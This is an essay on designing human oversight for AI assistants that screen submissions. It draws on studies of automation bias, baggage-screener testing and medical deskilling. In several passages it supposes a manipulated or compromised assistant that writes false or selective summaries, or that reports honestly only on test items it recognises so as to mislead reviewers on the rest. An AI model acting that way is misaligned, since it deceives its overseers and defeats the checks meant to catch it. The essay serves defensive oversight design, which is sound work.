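An assistant that reads outsiders' material needs very few permissions. It can read one submission at a time, keep no notes afterwards, and return a report in a fixed form. It doesn't need to send messages, change records or approve anything. A submission written to manipulate the assistant could still cause a false report about that submission, but it couldn't affect reports on other people's work or carry out a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends similar limits on AI agents, mainly to save people's attention for decisions that need it. These limits make the assistant less useful. Without memory, it can't notice that two applicants sent in the same text, and someone has to maintain its house rules by hand.

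The reviewer also needs to see the original beside the summary, along with who submitted it and when. The review software should fetch these from the organisation's own records, because an assistant that writes a false summary could also misquote the document. But having the original on the screen is not enough, as Skitka's flight simulator experiment showed. Linking each statement in the summary to a passage in the original makes checking faster, but the links only cover what the summary mentions. A fixed list of questions partly solves this. If the form has a row for new network connections, the maintainer can see when the assistant has left it blank, and can check an answer of "none" with a search.

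A separate component should show the reviewer what they are about to approve, such as the files affected, the permissions added or the account that will receive money. It would take this information from the change itself and ignore the assistant's text. After the review, it should check the system's records to confirm that a rejected change was not made. This protects the reviewer from a false description, but an inattentive reviewer can still approve a harmful change. In Anthropic's study of software testers, most people approved a dangerous command even though the permission prompt displayed it.

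### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to make people think is to ask for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 crowdworkers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others used three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to interrupt quick, habitual decisions. People had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

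| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The table pools the three designs, which did not differ detectably, so 27% is not an estimate for judging first alone. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose a design. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Their share of fully correct replacements when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's share rose from 3%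 to 6%, an increase that could be chance.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) later isolated the effect of judging first in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people to assess from witness statements whether defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. A supposed AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

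Most of that advantage then disappeared. When the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and the difference could be chance. Few people adopted the AI's answer (10 of 74 in the first group and 15 of 76 in the second). The rest of those who got it wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt, as if to compromise. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were accurate in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

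Experts may hold on to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results, then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They accepted 65% of the findings the AI flagged, while the 11 who saw the AI's results from the start accepted 71%. On findings radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% correct compared with 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Nineteen people are too few to be sure of such small differences.

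Judging each image before seeing the AI's results added no detectable time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. However, people who judge first gain less from good advice. The AI in this study was more accurate than the radiologists, so an employer worried only about ordinary errors could reasonably show its results first. The risk of manipulation gives employers more reason to have radiologists judge first, despite this drawback.

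The participants in the criminal cases changed their minds after seeing wrong advice, so the first judgement is probably most useful as a record. The software can store it and refer any large disagreement with the assistant to another person, whatever the reviewer decides later. Agudo and colleagues propose a similar process in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settles any discrepancy. It is better not to leave the referral to the reviewer, because Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who had already committed to a judgement were less likely than others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

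Other kinds of forcing have a weaker record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 150 people whose chatbot tried to manipulate their choices while they planned a trip and a work presentation. A well-timed warning cut the share of its recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the share was 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either figure. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives designers no reason to add compulsory writing. Unlike the labels in Smith and colleagues' DISARM interface, the warnings came from a separate AI model, whose output matched the scripted manipulation only about 80% of the time.

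### Evidence that is quick to check

A reviewer who disagrees with the assistant needs a fast way to find out who is right. Longer explanations are a poor substitute, since people in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues did worst when the AI was wrong and they saw its explanation immediately. *AI Watchdog* cites research with 731 people in which explanations helped only where they made checking easy. The assistant should therefore return something that the maintainer can test in a minute, such as a line number, a failing test, or a figure with the page it came from, instead of a paragraph about why a change is safe.

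It also helps if the assistant describes what it found without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often when the emergency involved African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions remained unbiased. Withholding recommendations makes the assistant less convenient, since the reviewer has to work out what each flag implies.

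Evidence that is easy to check can still be selective. A compromised assistant could cite ten accurate lines and omit the eleventh.

### Reading a random sample without AI

Only someone who reads items the assistant has passed can find out what it omits. The software should choose these items at random, and the reader should not see the assistant's report. Suppose the reader examines a share $s$ of all items and recognises a manipulated one with probability $d$. If $k$ items have been given false reports, the chance of finding at least one of them is roughly

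$$1-(1-sd)^k.$$

With a 10% sample and a reader who recognises 80% of manipulated items, the chance of catching at least one is 92% if there are 30 manipulated items, 34% if there are five, and 8% if there is one. Sampling is therefore good at revealing an assistant that someone has altered for many submissions, but it will usually miss a single planted item. It also gives the organisation an estimate of the assistant's ordinary miss rate.

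Each item in the sample takes as much work to review as it would without AI. Problems will be rare in the sample, so readers will be prone to miss them (the prevalence effect), though seeded test items can measure how much they miss. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who have worked with a biased AI can keep making its errors after they stop using it. Someone who hasn't been using the assistant is therefore a better reader for the sample.

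### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but each may also be less careful because the other will check. Suppose one reviewer alone catches 60% of problems. Two who work independently and equally well would catch 84%. If knowing about each other lowers each one's catch rate to 40%, together they catch 64%, which is four percentage points more than one reviewer alone, at twice the cost.

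Adding people did not help in the experiments by Skitka and Wolfe described earlier. Their participants worked side by side, so the results may not apply to two reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts. Mitchell and colleagues propose an additional human review for consequential actions but don't test it.

A second review probably works best when both reviewers record a decision before seeing the other's, and each has some questions that only they answer. This makes it harder for either to leave responsibility to the other. At least one of them should work from the original material instead of the assistant's summary, because if both read the same false summary, they will share its error however careful they are.

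The choice of which decisions trigger the second review also matters. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues note that another person must validate any change an official makes to the system's estimate, and that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. This rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, though it may not be the cause of the low rate. Where an attacker wants an approval, approvals should require the second review.

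### Stakes, reversibility and plans

No organisation can do all this for every item. When choosing which items to check first, it is safer to rank them by $L$, the loss from a wrong decision, using facts the assistant can't change, such as the size of a payment or the systems a code change touches. The inequality used earlier, $p\,d\,L > c$, suggests starting where a check prevents the largest expected loss per minute, but that ranking also depends on $p$, the probability that a recommendation is wrong. An attacker controls $p$, and a compromised assistant could report a low risk for the items that need attention.

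$L$ should account for reversibility, because a mistake that someone can quickly undo does less harm than a permanent one. An organisation can often make decisions more reversible, for example by paying a grant in instalments or releasing new code to a few users first. This limits the damage from a missed problem without requiring anyone to review more closely, though it also delays honest people.

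*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that people can't approve every action an AI agent takes in a long task, and that they should decide at defined points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would also relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, but a good record is weak evidence that an agent will resist manipulation, because an attacker can wait until the checks are relaxed.

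Approving plans is one way to give users fewer and more meaningful decisions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But an agent writes its plan before it reads the material that might manipulate it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Finished work can depart from the request with no obvious sign. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which aims to identify the decisions a user should verify, includes test cases in which software leaves out a requirement or changes its meaning.

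Approving each action would avoid this gap, but people stop reading the prompts. A workable compromise is for the reviewer to approve the plan, have software enforce its limits, and make a separate decision before anything irreversible. The reviewer then examines the finished work as a batch, with every change marked, because related actions are easier to judge together. However, the reversible actions have already happened by then.

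### Protecting the system and the people in it

These measures assume that the software around the assistant is sound. Ditz and colleagues at the Federal Office for Information Security list six hardening measures as the minimum for protecting it.

- Intrusion detection monitors computers and networks for break-ins.
- Encryption protects data in transit and in storage.
- Network management detects and filters floods of traffic.
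- Transparency about components, training data and dependencies helps people to trace an altered model or plug-in.
- Training prepares overseers for deception, threats and bribes, with simulated attacks, protected channels for reporting pressure, and rules on declaring conflicts of interest.
- Red teaming has an independent group attack the system as a real adversary would.

The first three mostly protect against outsiders who break in, intercept data or overload the network. They do little about a manipulated application, which arrives through the proper channel. Red teaming is most relevant to a reviewing assistant, because the testers can examine the whole path from a submission to a person's decision. Ditz and colleagues leave it to future research to evaluate how well common hardening measures work for human oversight.

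In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. They sort their proposals into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
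|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first; choosing when to see the AI's output; being asked what evidence would change one's mind |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; batch review; automated checks of properties that need no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop asking for evidence |
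| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in judging AI output |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts |
| Role design | Qualified reviewers who gain nothing from an approval; no targets that reward volume |

Much of this design draws on earlier research, but nobody has tested the combination. The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measurements. It also notes that breaks, rotation and separate roles keep working when a reviewer's judgement is already poor, which is an advantage over measures that depend on the reviewer's effort.

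People also need to find the job worth doing. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, examine borderline cases, or grade tests that were easy and enjoyable.

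Faas and colleagues derived four requirements from the discussions: overseers want a clear role, insight into how the AI reaches its decisions, a meaningful contribution of their own, and contact with colleagues and the AI. The researchers combined these with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designing oversight screens. The study is useful for understanding motivation, but it did not compare how many errors people caught using different designs. Some of the preferred strategies would fail against an attacker. A manipulated assistant can give a weak application a high score, and a reviewer who concentrates on borderline cases would never look at that application.

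### A grant office with 1,000 applications

Suppose a grant office has 1,000 applications, money for 50 grants, an AI assistant and two members of staff. Reading an application in full takes 30 minutes, so reading them all once would take 500 hours. Instead, the assistant writes a summary, a score and a recommendation for each application. Each staff member reads 500 summaries, at three minutes each, and opens the original only if something looks odd, so a false summary can lead to a grant without anyone reading the application.

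In the redesigned process, the assistant handles one application at a time and gives no score or recommendation. For each of five criteria it points to a passage, and the office's software displays that passage from the original. A staff member then scores the application.

The other staff member reads the 100 highest-scoring applications in full and scores them without seeing the assistant's notes or the first score. They do the same for 60 of the remaining 900, which the software picks at random. For the 50 proposed grants, the person who did the first screening also reads the full application, and the head of the office settles disagreements. Finally, the payment system shows the recipient, amount and bank account from its own records for confirmation.

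| Step | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Screening 1,000 applications | 50 | 67 (4 minutes each) |
| Full reading of the top 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Full reading of 60 others at random | 0 | 30 |
| Second full reading of 50 proposed grants | 0 | 25 |
| Settling 20 disagreements | 0 | 5 (15 minutes each) |
| Confirming 50 payments | 0 | 2.5 (3 minutes each) |
| Total | 50 | about 180 |

The redesign adds about 130 hours, or roughly 62 for each staff member and five for the head. That is a large increase, but the total is still little more than a third of the time needed to read everything once. Setting up the software would take additional time.

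Suppose five weak applications receive falsely favourable notes. All five could win grants under the old process. If the first full reading in the new process exposes 80% of them and the second exposes half of the rest, an average of 0.5 would get through. The second reader's rate is lower because anything the first reader missed is probably harder to recognise. With only two staff, the second reader has also seen the assistant's notes during screening, so an outside reader would be better for the largest grants.

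Good applications that the assistant misrepresents as weak have less protection. Each has a one in 15 chance of being in the random sample. If there are five, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 29%, and if there are 50, it is 97%. The office could also send rejected applicants the assistant's notes on their applications, so they can point out what it omitted. Answering them would take more time.

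Someone also has to look at the results as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they look for patterns across many cases and change the system. The head of the grant office could compare the scores from the random sample with the screening scores and, if the gap suddenly widened, suspend the assistant before anyone knew the cause.

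### Should people approve routine actions at all?

The grant office still asks people to screen every application. There is a good case for replacing human approval of AI agents' routine actions with automated checks. In Anthropic's study, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and the testers stopped few of those it missed. Automated checks don't tire, and fixed rules can catch errors that AI judges share. Human approval given almost automatically can also do harm by making everyone else think someone is in control.

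Mitchell and colleagues dispute the bolder argument that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that current regulations and safety frameworks require oversight, though requiring oversight doesn't show that it works. Their more persuasive reply concerns training on human preferences. People prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less critical, so their approval is a poor guide to whether an AI is safe to run without oversight.

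There is also less reason to rely on automated checks when the right decision depends on what someone wanted. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode often missed unauthorised actions that closely resembled authorised ones. The person who made the request might have caught them. An automated check must also be separate from the reviewing assistant, or one manipulated system could again determine the outcome on its own.

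Another reason to involve a person in rare decisions with serious or permanent consequences is that somebody has to answer for them. A name on an approval isn't enough, because responsibility, as Sterz and colleagues understand it, also requires knowledge, causal power and self-control. A person who approves hundreds of commands a day may be little more than a scapegoat, but it is fair to hold someone to account for three decisions a week if they have the original documents, enough time and the authority to refuse.

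Automating routine approvals also costs reviewers their everyday practice, so the organisation has to provide that practice in some other way.

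## Testing and maintaining reviewers' attention and skill

A maintainer who approved all 1,000 code changes in the earlier queue without reading them would be right 99% of the time, and their approval log would look much like a careful colleague's. Time spent and signed forms are also poor evidence of careful review, as the experiments on confirmation bias and the pilots' false memories showed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed level across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. A correct final result is also weak evidence of good oversight, because the agent may have made no mistake.

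A direct way to test reviewers is to give them a problem the testers already know about and record how they respond. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and recovery afterwards. Measuring detection alone is not enough, because a maintainer may notice a flaw, comment on it and approve the change anyway. The test also needs harmless items, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

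### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports have the most developed version of such a test, called threat image projection. The idea is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Donald Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

1. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag. It does this for 1% to 4% of bags.
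2. The screener, who knows that the system is running but not which bags it has altered, presses a button if something looks suspicious.
3. The software immediately tells the screener whether the item was fictional. It also points out fictional items that the screener missed.
4. If the item was fictional, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If the screener raised the alarm over something real, staff search the bag.
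5. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's catch rate, often every six months. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more projected items also caught more real ones. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their score on projected items.

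The scores overstated the screeners' performance, though. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones, around 90% in the later years. An airport can therefore use the scores to compare screeners or track changes over time, but it shouldn't assume that a screener who scores 90% will catch 90% of real bombs.

### Whether test items improve detection

Test items could also make people better at the job by making problems less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. Outsiders can't easily check such results in the United States, where performance data from the system are secret.

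In the paper's own four experiments, students looked for letters on a screen. In the first, 102 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target, with and without 50 extra displays that came with feedback. For 50 of the students, the extra displays always contained a target and were scattered among the ordinary ones. The other 52 saw the extra displays in a single block, and only half of those displays contained a target. Both arrangements helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

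When students had to look for both a T and an O but all the extra targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked sooner at shapes resembling the frequent test target but did not inspect more of the display, which may explain the difference. Similarly, if most of a maintainer's test items involve stolen passwords, the maintainer may learn to look for network connections without getting better at noticing a weakened permission check.

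Adding test items can also increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked volunteers to find faint targets among lookalikes, as a radiologist might. In one arrangement, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and the time saved was used to add test items, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the reported targets. The test items raised the catch rate and probably the false alarm rate, with no clear improvement in the ability to tell targets from lookalikes.

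That null result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the comparison was with a second reader, not a single reader working without test items. But the volunteers also slowed down. In the experiment with letters, their average time to declare an image empty rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. Suspicious code is often ambiguous, so a software team can expect some extra false alarms and slower reviews too.

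### Building a test for AI-assisted review

A seeded test item is a known problem that an organisation places in the review queue to test whether the reviewer catches it. When an assistant reads the queue first, the result depends on both the item and the assistant's report. To see what the reviewer contributes, a team needs to test items with and without a problem, pairing each kind with both correct and incorrect reports.

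| Test item | Assistant's report | What the reviewer's decision reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Flags the problem | Whether the reviewer acts on a correct warning |
| Harmful | Clears the item | Whether the reviewer can find a problem without help |
| Harmless | Flags a problem | Whether the reviewer can dismiss a false alarm |
| Harmless | Clears the item | How often the reviewer rejects sound work unprompted |

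Only harmful items that the assistant has wrongly cleared can show whether a reviewer judges independently of it. The share of these items that the reviewer catches measures $r_u$, the share of unflagged problems that the reviewer finds, in the formula for the overall catch rate. A reviewer who always follows the assistant's recommendation would catch every flagged test item and none of the wrongly cleared ones, and so would get a perfect score if the team used only flagged items.

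Wrongly cleared items can come from the assistant's real mistakes, such as a flaw it missed that turned up after release. These tend to be hard for people too. The team can also attach a false "no problem found" report to an ordinary flaw, which is closer to what a reviewer would face if someone had compromised the assistant. The team should record the two kinds separately, because a reviewer could do well on one and badly on the other.

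Reviewers need to learn afterwards that the team wrote the false report. Otherwise they may conclude that the assistant is worse than it is and start rejecting its good advice. They also need to recheck any real material in the item, as screeners do, because catching a planted flaw can make the rest seem safe. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is harmless once the system tells them it contains no projected item.

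Software separate from the assistant should choose the test items, store the answers and prevent any harmful test change from being released. If the assistant could identify the test items, a compromised assistant might report on them honestly and mislead the reviewer about the rest. Invented submissions are safer than altered versions of real people's work, because altering a submission can deny an honest author a fair review, as nearly happened at NeurIPS.

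### How many test items are enough

Suppose a reviewer's true catch rate is $p$ and the team wants to estimate it to within a margin $m$. For a 95% interval, meaning one calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests, it needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

test items. With $p = 0.9$ and $m = 0.05$, this gives 138, or about 140. If the reviewer caught 126 of 140, the team could say that the true rate was probably between 85% and 95%.

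For a reviewer who catches nine of ten test items, the same formula gives a margin of about 19 percentage points, which would put the upper limit above 100%. An exact calculation gives an interval from 56% to 99.7%. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would catch at least nine of ten about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would catch eight or fewer about 26% of the time. An organisation that disciplined reviewers based on ten items would often discipline the wrong people.

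All 140 items have to be of the kind the team wants to measure. If only 20 of them are harmful items that the assistant wrongly cleared, the team still knows little about the reviewer's independence. The team may also need more than 140 such items, because the margin of error is widest when the true catch rate is near 50%. At a rate of 50%, the team would need about 385 items to get within five percentage points.

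A maintainer who reviews 1,000 changes a month and receives 20 test items in that time would need seven months to reach 140. At ten minutes each, the items would take about 23 hours. A smaller team can pool its results, using ten items from each of 14 reviewers to estimate the team's average. The average doesn't show which reviewers are struggling, and its margin of error will be somewhat wider if their abilities differ a lot.

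Ranking people is a different problem from estimating a rate. It depends on reliability, the share of the differences between scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that reliability grew with the number of test items as the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts,

$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1},$$

where $r_1$ is the reliability of the original test and $r_2$ that of a test $k$ times as long. In the first half-year, 93 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a rough comparison of groups. It took 357 to reach 0.9, the level that the researchers consider ideal when a score has consequences for the person. By the last half-year those numbers had doubled to 189 and 728. Average scores had risen so far that most screeners were close to the top, leaving little to tell them apart. The researchers couldn't determine whether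 the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images, and they advise airports to replace the easy ones.

### Recognisable tests and deliberate opponents

Some test images have visible faults that reveal they are tests, for example when a projected bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 professional screeners 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the projected item. About one image in six contained such a fault. Poor alignment made items slightly easier to find. The researchers estimate that without poor alignment, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

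Faults were much rarer when the software projected an item into a bag (7%) than among loose objects in a tray (45%), so airports can avoid many faults by projecting items into bags. In code and documents, an unfamiliar contributor, an unusual writing style or a file that nobody else mentions can reveal that an item is a test. A team could check for these signs by asking experienced reviewers to guess which items are tests. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate partly measures how well reviewers recognize tests.

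Test items also make harmful changes more common in the queue. In the earlier queue, one of the 892 changes that the assistant cleared was harmful. If the team adds 27 harmful test items with clean reports, about one cleared change in 33 is harmful. People catch a larger share of problems when problems are more common, so the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate before testing began. This isn't a problem if the tests are permanent, since reviewers then keep working under the new conditions. But a good result from a one-month audit is weak evidence of how well reviewers will do once the test items are gone.

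The largest gap between tests and real attacks is that test items are selected at random, while an attacker chooses what they expect to get past the reviewer. Suppose a maintainer catches 118 of 120 ordinary test items but only 8 of 20 that alter the scripts used to build the software. The overall catch rate is 90%, but an attacker who knows or guesses the weak spot would be caught only 40% of the time. Results for each type of problem are therefore more useful than the average, though each type then needs enough test items of its own.

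In the covert tests at airports, screeners' odds of finding an item were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest. Buser and colleagues argue that projected images can't replace covert tests, which also cover manual searches and remind screeners that real threats exist. The equivalent for a reviewing assistant is an occasional exercise in which independent testers choose the items to try to get one approved. Such an exercise finds weaknesses but doesn't estimate the ordinary catch rate.

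### Breaks, rotation, feedback and training

European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another position. Buser (2023) writes that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, such as Mackworth's clock test. Her doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tests whether the limit makes sense for baggage screening.

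In a laboratory experiment, 71 professional screeners inspected images of bags for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others without. Breaks had no detectable effect on how well they found prohibited items, and neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress. Prohibited items appeared in at least one image in eight, far more often than at a real checkpoint, so the task may have been less monotonous than the real job.

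A four-month field study then let 22 airport screeners work for up to an hour at a time. Their catch rate fell during a session only when they inspected many images per minute. They could stop whenever they felt tired and did so after 35 minutes on average, so the longest sessions came from people who still felt able to continue. Their catch rate might have been worse if a manager had required them to work the full hour. The study also couldn't isolate the effect of rotation, because it didn't analyse changes in detection among colleagues who changed position after 20 minutes.

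Given these results, a software team or a journal has little reason to copy the 20-minute rule, because its reviewers also work through separate items that stay on the screen. Limiting items per hour looks more promising. Breaks are still worthwhile for the reviewers' own sake, and they matter more for someone watching an agent's actions live.

Feedback works best on seeded test items. Caruso and colleagues linked feedback after every display to greater reluctance to report rare targets, but feedback on seeded items shows reviewers problems that were really there. Reviewers also learn from it when the assistant's reports were wrong. Participants in the adviser experiments needed such feedback before they would discount a bad adviser. In the last letter experiment, seeded targets helped even without feedback, but mainly for the type of target that appeared often.

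Training about automation bias has a weaker record. In Skitka's flight simulator it reduced commission errors a little but not omission errors, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite their AI training. Everyone in that trial was trained, so they might have done even worse without it. Organisations can reasonably include such training, but they can only find out whether it worked by testing reviewers with wrongly cleared items.

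### Do reviewers lose the skill they need?

A reviewer can stay alert and still become less able to find problems unaided. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen. A 2025 paper by Budzyń and colleagues examined what happened when 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using such a system for some of their patients.

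According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for other factors.

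The study's design does not rule out other explanations. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it had no comparison group that never received it. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the results. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have searched less thoroughly because they had grown used to help. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking growths, which would fit that explanation.

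A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

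| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4%, while still using AI for other patients |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI had gone |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI had gone |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' later results were almost the same as their first ones. AI had helped them while it was on, but their own skill had not detectably changed. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

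The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Its uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained months of ordinary experience by then. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the doctors in their own trial had stopped. They suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

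Two other studies are somewhat reassuring but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced, although growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors trained with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

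### Regular practice without the assistant

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to preserve skill, but they base this on research on automation and do not test it. The doctors in the Polish study never stopped working without AI, and they averaged 34 unaided examinations each in the three months when their detection rate was lower. If AI did cause the fall, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it.

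The difference between the Polish and Norwegian results matters for how an organisation uses practice. The Polish doctors were like reviewers who depend on an assistant most of the week and occasionally read a random sample without it. Their results suggest that such reviewers may search less thoroughly than people who never use the assistant. The Norwegian doctors were like reviewers whose organisation has had to switch the assistant off, and they performed about as well as before. Both comparisons are loose, since finding a growth on a screen is a different skill from judging code or a grant application.

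Unaided practice is still worth some time, because reviewers will need to work alone if the organisation suspends a compromised assistant. The practice should include cases with known problems, and reviewers should get feedback on them. A maintainer who reads 50 ordinary changes without help may not see a single harmful one, and so gets little practice at spotting them. The grant office in the earlier example already has its staff read 60 randomly chosen applications without the assistant's notes. It could add five invented applications with serious flaws, which would take two and a half more hours to read, and discuss any missed flaws with staff afterwards.

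Five test items would give staff practice but could not show whether their skill was declining. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 84%, an organisation would need about 490 test items before the fall and another 490 after it. A small office could get that many only by sharing test items and results with other offices that do similar work.
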